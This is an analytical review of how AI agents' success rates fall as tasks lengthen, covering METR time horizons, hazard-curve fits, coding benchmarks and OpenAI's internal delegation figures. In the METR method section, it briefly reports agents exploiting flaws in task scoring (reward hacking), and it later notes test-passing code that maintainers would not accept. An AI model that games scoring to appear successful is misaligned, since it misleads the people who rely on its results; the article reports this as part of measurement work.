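Utsho and colleagues describe this pattern as a collapse resembling a phase transition, but their method can't distinguish a sudden drop from a steady decline. They define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, and every declining curve has such a point. They expected genuine reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly, but constant hazard can look just as abrupt on the Tower of Hanoi. Their difficulty levels combine different measures, such as the number of disks and the number of empty Sudoku squares, so the squaring check can't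 be applied to the averages.

*LEAD* tests execution more directly, using a newer model, GPT-5.2. Its prompts give the optimal strategy for Checker Jumping rather than a search procedure, and the model must write down both its move and the resulting board. The researchers can therefore tell whether it chose the wrong move or chose the right one but recorded the result incorrectly. The few moves that GPT-5.2 usually got wrong on a large board could alone cause a sharp drop in accuracy at the board size where they first appear.

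GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are behind the best models of late 2026, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are probably out of date. Even with older models, the limit depends heavily on the method. One system has solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, by splitting the work into single moves and voting on each.

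## How does agents' success change as tasks take people longer?

Nobody can say in advance how many steps it will take to repair a program, as they can for the Tower of Hanoi, so METR measures the length of such tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the study by Kwa and colleagues, introduced this approach. METR's chart of time horizons has become one of the most cited measures of AI progress.

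### How METR calculates a time horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The original suite had 170 tasks, and the version that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced in January 2026 has 228. The calculation has four steps:

1. METR sets each task's length from the successful times of skilled professionals. They have about five years' experience on average, and there are typically about four attempts per task.
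2. METR picks a scaffold for the model using a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent six times on each test task, up to a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring and correct their scores.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. Tasks from large families of similar tasks count for less.
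4. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths at which the fitted curve passes through those success rates.

The curve can be written as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the task length in human working time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. Each doubling of the length multiplies the odds of failure (failures per success) by 2^b. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on the original tasks corresponds to a b of about 0.87, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An average agent would therefore succeed on 50% of tasks at its horizon, 35% of tasks twice as long and 23% of tasks four times as long. With a constant hazard, the last two figures would be 25% and 6%.

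METR estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve each time (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The resulting intervals are wide. On the newer suite, GPT-5's 50% horizon is 214 minutes, with a 95% interval from 117 to 480 minutes.

### What the horizon does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work alone. It also doesn't mean that people can hand every shorter task to an agent, because, as METR's researchers point out, some work is only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more.

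METR times people who have never seen the task before. It compares them to new employees or freelancers, who may need far longer than someone who already knows the code. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may therefore be unable to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields, the time a task takes people barely predicts an agent's success, so a time horizon stops being a useful measure. When METR extended the method to other fields, it set aside any benchmark where doubling task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half of the models. Nguyen and Fithian cite video understanding as a field where the relationship was weak.

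### What the 80% horizon adds

One number can't describe a curve, but two can say something about its shape. If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon must be ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or 3.1, times the 80% horizon. A larger ratio means that success falls more gradually. The other two curves allow any ratio:

- For a Weibull curve with shape k, the ratio is 3.1^(1/k).
- For METR's logistic curve, it is 4^(1/b), which is about 5 for the average slope.

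When METR released GPT-5's time horizons on the original suite, tdo (2025) reported them in *tdko's Shortform* as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. A Weibull curve matches both reported horizons with k = 0.67, and a logistic curve does with b = 0.81.

The table shows the success rate each curve predicts for tasks of other lengths. All three curves pass through 50% at 137 minutes, and the Weibull and logistic curves also pass through 80% at 25 minutes.

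| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.5% | 97% | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| 137 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 20% | 26% |
| 40 hours | under 0.01% | 0.9% | 9% |

The Weibull and logistic curves are hard to tell apart for tasks of up to eight hours but differ tenfold at 40 hours. METR's suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Nguyen and Fithian put the longest at about 30 hours, so there is the least data where the curves differ most.

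### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Ord's half-life model was a reasonable first description of METR's results, but ratios like GPT-5's are too large to fit it. Hamilton (2026) fitted the Weibull curve instead and found that k was below 1 for every model, and between roughly 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. Ord accepted the result. If Hamilton's result is right, agents do better than the half-life model suggests on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

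Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve. Each curve fitted better for seven models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. Because the logistic curve is normally used to describe how hard test questions are, not how long something survives, these results give no particular reason to think in terms of a hazard. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart by their failure rates on very easy tasks.

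More capable models had much lower failure rates overall, but k showed no clear relationship with capability. For people attempting the same tasks, k was about 0.37. Hamilton suggests that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, whereas models make random errors throughout.

But if people's k were this low, they would also fail surprisingly many short tasks. Suppose a person and a model both succeed on 37% of tasks of some length, with a k of 0.37 for the person and 0.75 for the model. On tasks a tenth as long, the person would succeed 65% of the time and the model 84%. A more likely explanation for some of those failures is that METR's contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. METR leaves failed attempts out of its task lengths for the same reason.

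A k below 1 may also just reflect the mix of easy and hard tasks. By Zhao's check for a logistic curve, every task could have a constant hazard if the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon. GPT-5's ratio is 5.5, so each task could still have a constant hazard, though it can't be the same for all tasks.

### Has the ratio grown?

METR's figures suggest that agents succeed less often as tasks take people longer. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people 1 hour 3 minutes, and 50% of the time on tasks that take them 14 hours 30 minutes.

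| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Weibull k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 870 minutes | 63 minutes | 13.8 | 0.43 |

From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold, while the 80% horizon grew only 2.5-fold. A commenter on the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* found this odd because the two horizons had historically grown at the same rate.

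The newer model's reliability may not really decline so much more gradually. METR measured Opus 4.6 on the newer suite and the other two models on the original one. In March 2026 it also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Such a penalty usually pulls a slope towards zero, so if it was too strong, it would have made the ratio too large.

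The fitted curves also cross at a task length of about five minutes, which implausibly implies that Opus 4.6 is less reliable than GPT-5 on shorter tasks. A few odd failures can have this effect. In the discussion of *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs*, a commenter noted that Grok 4, which had an unusually large ratio, had failed at tasks of 2 seconds, 2 minutes and 2 hours. Failing a task that takes a person two seconds is weak evidence about performance on long tasks, but it flattens the whole logistic curve and so lowers the 80% horizon.

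The best evidence against a growing ratio is that predictions improve when all models share one slope, and therefore one ratio. METR fits a separate slope for each model. Nguyen and Fithian compared the two approaches, and the shared slope gave better predictions for tasks left out of the fit on 11 of 12 measures. With a ratio of 5 for every model, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would be about 2 hours 54 minutes instead of 63 minutes.

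That difference matters to anyone using an 80% horizon to decide what to delegate, and so does what the 80% refers to. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which the 80% horizon changed about tenfold depending on whether it described a task of typical difficulty for its length or allowed for the full range of difficulty at that length.

### What the smooth curve leaves out

A logistic curve is smooth whatever the data look like. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on LessWrong, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The model succeeded on about 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, and on none that took two to four. A constant hazard would predict about 36% for the longer group. The fitted curve passes between the two results, so it doesn't show the sudden drop.

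The sharp drop at two hours is probably due to the particular tasks tested. The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, succeeded on about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of those that took four to sixteen hours. If length alone caused the drop, success would not have risen on the longer tasks. The two-to-four-hour group evidently contained some unusually hard tasks, which lowered both models' results.

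In six runs at each task near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, all six runs would have the same outcome on only 3% of tasks, rather than about two-thirds. Six successes don't show that an agent would always solve a task, because an agent with a 90% chance of success still has a 53% chance of succeeding six times in a row.

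Because of this split, an agent with a 50% success rate repeats its successes more often, but gains less from retries, than it would if every task were a coin toss. If the agent has an even chance on each task in the varying third, two runs both succeed on 42% of tasks rather than 25%. Even unlimited retries could raise its success rate only to about two-thirds. The average success rate may also fall smoothly as tasks get longer because fewer of them are ones the agent always solves.

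The same clustering appears across models. Zhao cites a study by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs. Averaged over the models, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, METR's average slope would make it nearly seven times shorter. So we would expect an agent with a two-hour horizon to succeed in all four runs on half of 50-minute tasks, instead of the 18-minute tasks that equal difficulty would imply.

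### A minute is not a fixed unit of difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model therefore needs only a small improvement to move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

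To allow for this, they replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve that all the systems share. They also estimated each system's general ability as a single number, based on which tasks the system solves, and did not convert it into minutes. After rescaling, these numbers matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure ability well but in units that are misleading in places.

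The correction matters most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the time of GPT-4. For the strongest systems in the study, all three methods gave nearly the same success curve. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could level off or rise steeply again among tasks longer than those in the current suite, and a straight-line fit would not reveal either change.

### Too few long tasks

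METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the 228-task suite. It added the warning in May 2026, along with its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Testers need tasks both shorter and longer than a model's 50% horizon to locate it, and the strongest models now fail at few of METR's tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less.

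The newer suite partly addresses this problem with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. This narrowed the estimates. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and estimates how long the rest would take them.

When METR changed its tasks, the horizons of the same models also changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes this mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. This supports several critics' complaint that a developer could raise a model's horizon by training it on the kinds of task METR uses, such as cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning code.

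### Uncertain human times

METR's calculation treats each task's length as exactly known, although two skilled people can take very different times over the same task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated METR's time horizons with this uncertainty included, and their uncertainty intervals became 14% wider. If METR's task times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

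Failed attempts are another source of doubt. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, but if someone gives up after five hours, the task may well take longer than that. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR objects that many contractors failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. On the other hand, METR's use of people who are new to the task lengthens the horizons, because someone familiar with the code would finish faster.

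An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor shifts the whole curve sideways but leaves the ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon unchanged. Random errors make the decline look more gradual than it is, because they put some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones. Such noise in the measured times may partly explain why Hamilton's k values are below 1.

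### Tidy tasks and the November 2026 update

METR's tasks are self-contained, well specified and can be scored by a program, whereas most jobs involve other people, unstated requirements and results that no program can check. METR acknowledges this difference and has evidence that it matters. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original suite, and in later work their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

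In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities have continued to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

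Two of the new tests used tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither result includes success rates at different task lengths, so they can't show whether success on such work falls faster with length. But they do show that a horizon measured on checkable tasks may not hold for judgement-based work that takes a person just as long.

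Extrapolating METR's results to real work is even riskier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) cites internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that such extrapolations greatly overstate the length of research tasks that AI can complete.

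## Do large software projects and real work show the same decline?

Most of METR's tasks fit into a working day, but real programs can take weeks to write, and programmers keep changing them afterwards. Researchers have built tests of writing large programs and of changing existing ones, and OpenAI and Google have begun to report how well agents do on tasks inside their own companies.

### Software, web research and documents

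How steeply success declines depends heavily on the field. *Beyond pass@1* tested ten open models on 396 tasks in three fields: changing Python code, researching on the web and processing documents. Each field's tasks are divided into four groups of 33 by estimated human working time. Each model attempted every task three times with each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 completed runs.

The study gives partial credit. Each task has three to six parts, whose weights add up to 1, and a run's score is the total weight of the parts the agent got right. In one task, the agent must repair code that sends too many database queries. It earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for reducing the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. The table shows the average scores with the simpler scaffold.

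| Human working time | Software | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 2 hours | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Scores on document tasks hardly fell as the tasks got longer. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, whereas a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. Human working time therefore overstates how long document tasks are for an agent.

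On software tasks of more than 30 minutes, the average success rate was 43%, but the ten models fell into two groups. Five succeeded in 70% to 82% of runs, and the other five in 0.5% to 21%.

All-or-nothing scoring can't be the main reason for the decline, because most failed runs fell far short of completing the task. Across all three fields, 53% of runs on the longest tasks succeeded completely and the average score was 0.59, so failed runs earned on average only about 13% of the available credit. GLM-4.5 Air's runs ended before completing even the first part 1% of the time on the shortest tasks and 25% of the time on the longest. The researchers interpret this increase as one error leading to another, but it could equally mean that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

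They also conclude that success falls faster than constant hazard predicts. For Qwen3 30B, that conclusion depends on their assumption that tasks in the third group are four times as long as the shortest ones. But those tasks take people at least 30 minutes and the shortest take at most five, so they are at least six times as long. With that ratio, constant hazard predicts a success rate of 19% or less, which is lower than the model's actual rate of 22.2%.

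Results on short tasks poorly predicted results on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B both succeeded on about 75% of the shortest tasks, but on the longest, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 34% and Llama 3.3 70B on 55%. A pilot with only 19 tasks and a somewhat different set of models was also misleading. Its average software score was 0.30 on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and 0.68 on the longest ones, while the full study found higher scores on the shorter tasks.

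To detect runs that are breaking down, the researchers look at which tools the agent used in its last five calls. They calculate the entropy of this mix:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of the calls that went to each tool. H is 0 if all five calls used the same tool and 2.3 if each used a different one. The researchers flag a breakdown when H rises above 1.711, which with five calls means that the agent used at least four different tools.

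By this measure, DeepSeek V3 broke down in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, although these two had the best scores. No other model exceeded 4%. The researchers suggest that strong models try more ambitious plans, which sometimes get out of hand. A simpler explanation is that competent work also involves a variety of tools, so the measure flags some runs that are going well. It also misses an agent that keeps repeating one call, because the entropy of that is zero. (The scaffold stopped such loops separately.)

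The second scaffold let agents write notes, which then appeared in every prompt. It didn't improve any model's score on tasks over 30 minutes, and it lowered the scores of six. This may be partly because every run had to end within 70 steps and 120,000 input tokens, and note-taking used up some of both.

### Rebuilding a whole program

MirrorCode, a 2026 benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, tests agents on much larger programs. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original from the command line, and its version must reproduce the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests. According to The Decoder, the 25 programs include compression tools, interpreters and bioinformatics software. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs.

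One of the programs Opus 4.7 rebuilt was gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do this. The model took 14 hours and cost $251. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the researchers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

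An agent in MirrorCode can compare its program's output with the original's after every change, so it can find and repair most of its errors. If every wrong line instead made the whole program fail, a model would need an error rate of about one in 23,000 lines to have an even chance of writing 16,000 lines correctly. Few real projects allow such complete checking, so success on them probably starts to fall at smaller sizes.

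Even without a cliff, a model can succeed on simple programs and fail on the most complex ones if the programs differ enough in size. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of rebuilding a program of 16,000 lines. Under constant hazard, it would have a 66% chance with 64,000 lines and practically none with 1.6 million. Consistent failure at 64,000 lines would therefore be evidence of a cliff, but constant hazard could explain failure at 1.6 million. An overall score of 56% doesn't distinguish between these cases.

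Program size is not the only thing that varies. Models have probably seen the original code of these open-source programs in training, which may have made some of them easier to rebuild. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on programs that did, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain most of the results. Budgets also vary. Many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task, which would have stopped the gotree run long before it finished and made a budget limit look like a limit on the model's ability.

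*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar task, in which the agent receives a program and its documentation and has to design the code from scratch. No model fully rebuilt any program, so the all-or-nothing results can't show where success begins to fall. The models also tended to put everything into a single file, whereas the human programmers divided the work into parts. A test that only compares outputs can't detect this difference, but it may matter a great deal to anyone who later has to change the program.

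### Changing the same program again and again

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests agents on 36 problems that require them to repeatedly extend their own code. The problems have 196 checkpoints in total, an average of 5.4 each. No agent solved a whole problem, and the best one solved 14.8% of the checkpoints.

This doesn't show that agents get worse at later checkpoints, because we would expect the best agent to complete none of the 36 problems even if the last checkpoint were no harder than the first. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each checkpoint would complete only 8% of five-checkpoint problems, and one with a 14.8% chance would complete 0.007%.

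The evidence on code quality is clearer. *SlopCodeBench* measures how much of the code is redundant and how concentrated its complexity is in a few places, which it calls structural erosion. Both got worse as the agents kept working, and faster than in a sample of human-maintained Python projects. Better instructions improved the initial code but didn't stop the decline.

The results don't establish that code quality decays first and causes tests to fail later, because the agents failed most checkpoints anyway. A better test would give an agent two programs that behave identically, one tidy and one eroded, and compare how often it makes the next change correctly in each.

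There is some evidence that code can pass its tests and still be poor. METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on issues from real software projects, and the model's solutions passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed some of the solutions by hand and found none that the maintainers could have accepted unchanged. If such defects build up unnoticed, the success rate on tests could stay high through several rounds of changes and then drop suddenly, although none of these benchmarks has shown this.

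### The tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's researchers without human intervention, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person. The success rates in the table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Each horizon is calculated by fitting a logistic curve like METR's through a pair of these rates, using the geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as the typical task lengths.

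| | 2–4 hours | 4–8 hours | Constant hazard predicts for 4–8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 5% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 21% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By the squaring check, success fell more slowly with task length in both months than it would under a constant hazard. The decline was about as steep as on METR's benchmark. Doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by 2.0 in March and 1.6 in October, compared with an average of about 1.8 on METR's original tasks.

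The overall success rate is much lower on real work, however. By this rough calculation, OpenAI's agents have an 80% horizon of only about 16 minutes, whereas GPT-5 already had a horizon of 25 minutes on METR's tasks in 2025, more than a year earlier.

The calculation assumes that tasks in the longer group typically take twice as long as those in the shorter group. If most tasks in the shorter and longer groups were instead close to the boundary, at about three and four hours respectively, the October rates would almost exactly match a constant hazard. This is a real possibility, because people and classifiers tend to estimate in round numbers.

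The kind of work affected success more than its length did. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. That gap is 54 percentage points, while doubling the task length lowered the success rate by 11 points in October. Monitoring may resemble the document tasks in *Beyond pass@1*, since watching a run for hours doesn't require many steps that depend on one another.

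OpenAI's lower figure counts only successes without intervention, so the other 75% can include tasks that an agent finished with some help, although Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes it as a failure rate. OpenAI reported in September that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

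When a person steps in, we also can't know whether the agent would have failed or later corrected itself. Longer tasks give people more opportunities to step in, so the rate of success without intervention can fall faster with length than the agents' ability does.

The September report also stated that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because the intern works under human direction and the definition sets no minimum success rate.

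### Selective delegation and uncertain outcomes

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same tasks. Suppose agents would succeed on 40% of one half of the longer tasks and 2% of the other. If researchers delegated all of them, the success rate would be 21%, which is what the squaring check predicts for October. If they delegated only the more promising half, it would be 40%. The decline will therefore look less steep than it is if researchers are more selective about the long tasks they delegate.

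The tasks people choose to delegate also change over time. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the rise since March could come from stronger models, from better decisions about what to delegate, or from both. But as people come to trust agents, they may also give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hold the success rate down even as the agents improve. OpenAI warns that the figures don't isolate changes in capability.

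For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each task succeeded and left out the uncertain cases. If long tasks more often end without a clear result, and many of those unclear cases are really failures, leaving them out inflates the success rate most for long tasks.

Even if the November figures leave out uncertain outcomes in the same way, this exclusion probably isn't the whole explanation for the flat decline, because it would require extreme assumptions. If a tenth of the outcomes in the shorter group and half of those in the longer group were uncertain, and all of them were failures, the true October success rates would be 41% and 17.5%, which is close to constant hazard. But exclusion, selective delegation and a mixture of easy and hard tasks could together explain the flat decline, so there is little reason to think that an agent becomes safer the longer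 it works.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam argues against extrapolating METR's chart by comparing projections with internal figures like these. One projection gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's horizon on internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above.

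The gap is smaller when Naam compares each company's internal horizon with the one projected for its own models. The projected horizon is 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. With the projections from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, the ratios are 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google.

Google's data come from its documentation for the model Gemini 4 Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also concludes that AI has not significantly sped up AI research from end to end, and that people are still involved even though agents are automating some parts.

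Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can score. Kinniment and colleagues tried to reduce this bias with more open-ended tasks. Large gaps between kinds of work are also not new. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR adds that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, although the price should roughly reflect the hours of work.

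Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in the forecasts. OpenAI's rates for March and October suggest something similar, but only for the 80% horizon, which rose by about 30% on the fitted curves while the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold. Either agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, or the tasks that researchers delegated changed. The 80% horizons also lie far outside the two-to-eight-hour range that the curves are based on, so small errors in the rates would change them a lot.

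Naam responds to three objections. One is that the comparison relies on the wrong measure. The long horizons were converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, rather than measured directly by METR. This is a serious weakness for the 26.7-hour figure, since METR considers even its direct measurements unreliable above 16 hours. But the conversion error would have to be enormous to explain a 33-fold gap.

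Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little of Anthropic's data because the company has published less detail. Its best-known figure is that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. But The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision, so the figure doesn't show how often Claude succeeds alone. A lead for Anthropic could also explain only the ratios that use the best models from any company, not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with projections for those same models.

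The objection about impossible tasks is harder to dismiss. METR tries to make sure that its tasks can be done, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix an experiment that can't work, or to find a bug that doesn't exist. Suppose a tenth of all delegated tasks are impossible, whatever their length, and the agent has a constant hazard on the rest. To reach 80% overall, it has to succeed on 89% of the possible tasks, which nearly halves its 80% horizon. If a fifth are impossible, even a flawless agent can't exceed 80%, so any agent that makes mistakes has no 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, shrinking by 15% if a tenth of the tasks are impossible and by 32% if a fifth are, so it is the fairer basis for comparing benchmarks with real work.

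## What makes a model that was succeeding break down?

Researchers have several explanations for why a run that was going well breaks down: the agent loses track of the current state of the task, small errors add up inside the model, the context grows too long, or the agent gets stuck in a loop or forgets its goal. Only some of these explanations predict a sudden drop in reliability.

### Losing track of the state

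In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai asked whether agents fail because their picture of the situation has become wrong. They built three simulated environments in which a program knows the true state after every step:

- In *StatefulPuzzle*, the agent moves objects between rooms, containers and slots to complete a series of subgoals.
- In *GraphNav*, it looks for a route through rooms whose doors depend on keys and switches.
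- In *ToolDAG*, it calls tools that need the outputs of earlier calls.

The researchers varied the state size, which is how many things the agent has to track (5, 10, 20 or 40), and the state dependency, which is how many conditions tie its actions to the current state (1, 2, 4 or 6). They ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times, with up to 40 steps per run.

The agent makes three calls to the model at each step. One reads a written record of the state and chooses an action, another updates the record with the result, and a third checks the action but can't change it. Because the record has a fixed format, the researchers could compare it with the true state throughout the run.

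In StatefulPuzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with 5 things to track and never with 20 or more. With 10, its success rate fell as dependency increased. GPT-4o mini handled somewhat larger states. In GraphNav, size and dependency both affected success, and in ToolDAG, greater dependency lowered success even at the smallest size.

Song and Cai then looked at failed runs near the boundary between success and failure. They counted the state as lost once the record's average accuracy over recent steps fell below half. Depending on the environment and model, the agent lost the state before its first invalid action in 71% to 78% of these runs, and at the same step in nearly all the others. The median lead was two steps. In Haiku's StatefulPuzzle runs, the record was on average 84% correct three steps before the first invalid action and 39% correct at that action.

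The agent's design partly explains this order. The call that chooses an action works from the record, so a wrong record will usually lead to a wrong action. The comparison also doesn't count valid actions that are mistakes, such as putting an object in a permitted but unhelpful place. The results are good evidence that a corrupted record often comes before an invalid action, but they don't show that the corrupted record was the original error.

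State sizes double from one setting to the next, so the main grid can't show whether success falls suddenly or steadily between 10 and 20. A finer scan at the lowest dependency put Haiku's boundary at about 14. A rough calculation also suggests that the hazard, or failure rate per step, rises steeply with state size. If every run takes 40 steps, 100 successes in 100 runs at size 5 imply a hazard below about 0.08%, and 100 failures in 100 runs at size 20 imply a hazard above 8%, so quadrupling the state size raised the hazard at least a hundredfold.

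That cliff appears as the amount of state grows, but not necessarily as tasks get longer. An agent that always has 20 things to track may be equally likely to fail at every step. Success would fall sharply with task length only if longer tasks also gave the agent more to track. A growing software project does this, but a ledger with five accounts still has five accounts after a thousand entries.

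The choice of environment weakens the evidence too. The researchers used StatefulPuzzle for their main tests because it was the only candidate that passed a pilot, which required both models' success to drop by at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring levels of dependency. Because they chose the test for its sharp drops, its results can't show how common such drops are. The pilot had only ten runs per level, so a 20-point drop could easily be due to chance. However, GraphNav and ToolDAG showed similar boundaries, which makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to one puzzle.

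In the finer scans, the boundary was at a state size of 18.9 for GPT-4o mini, 15.6 for GPT-4o, 14.0 for Haiku 4.5 and 9.8 for Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o mini reached it later than the larger GPT-4o, which doesn't fit Song and Cai's conclusion that stronger models reach it later. Because of this, and because all the models are small or old by late-2026 standards, the results give little basis for predicting where a current model would fail.

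### Small errors that add up inside the model

Raju and Netrapalli trace the small errors behind their threshold curve to *attention*, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. To add two long numbers, a model needs only a few digits at each step and should ignore the rest. If every irrelevant digit still has a slight influence, the total error grows with the length of the numbers.

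They turn this into a formula in three steps:

1. Before the model picks a token, its internal result differs from the correct one by an error with q components. Roughly speaking, q is the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one.
2. The components are random and follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Their typical size is σ × c, where c is the task length. Independent errors would grow only with the square root of c, but errors on similar digits tend to push in the same direction.
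3. The answer is wrong if the largest total error at any point in it exceeds a threshold τ.

For any q, the success rate is then

S(c) = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

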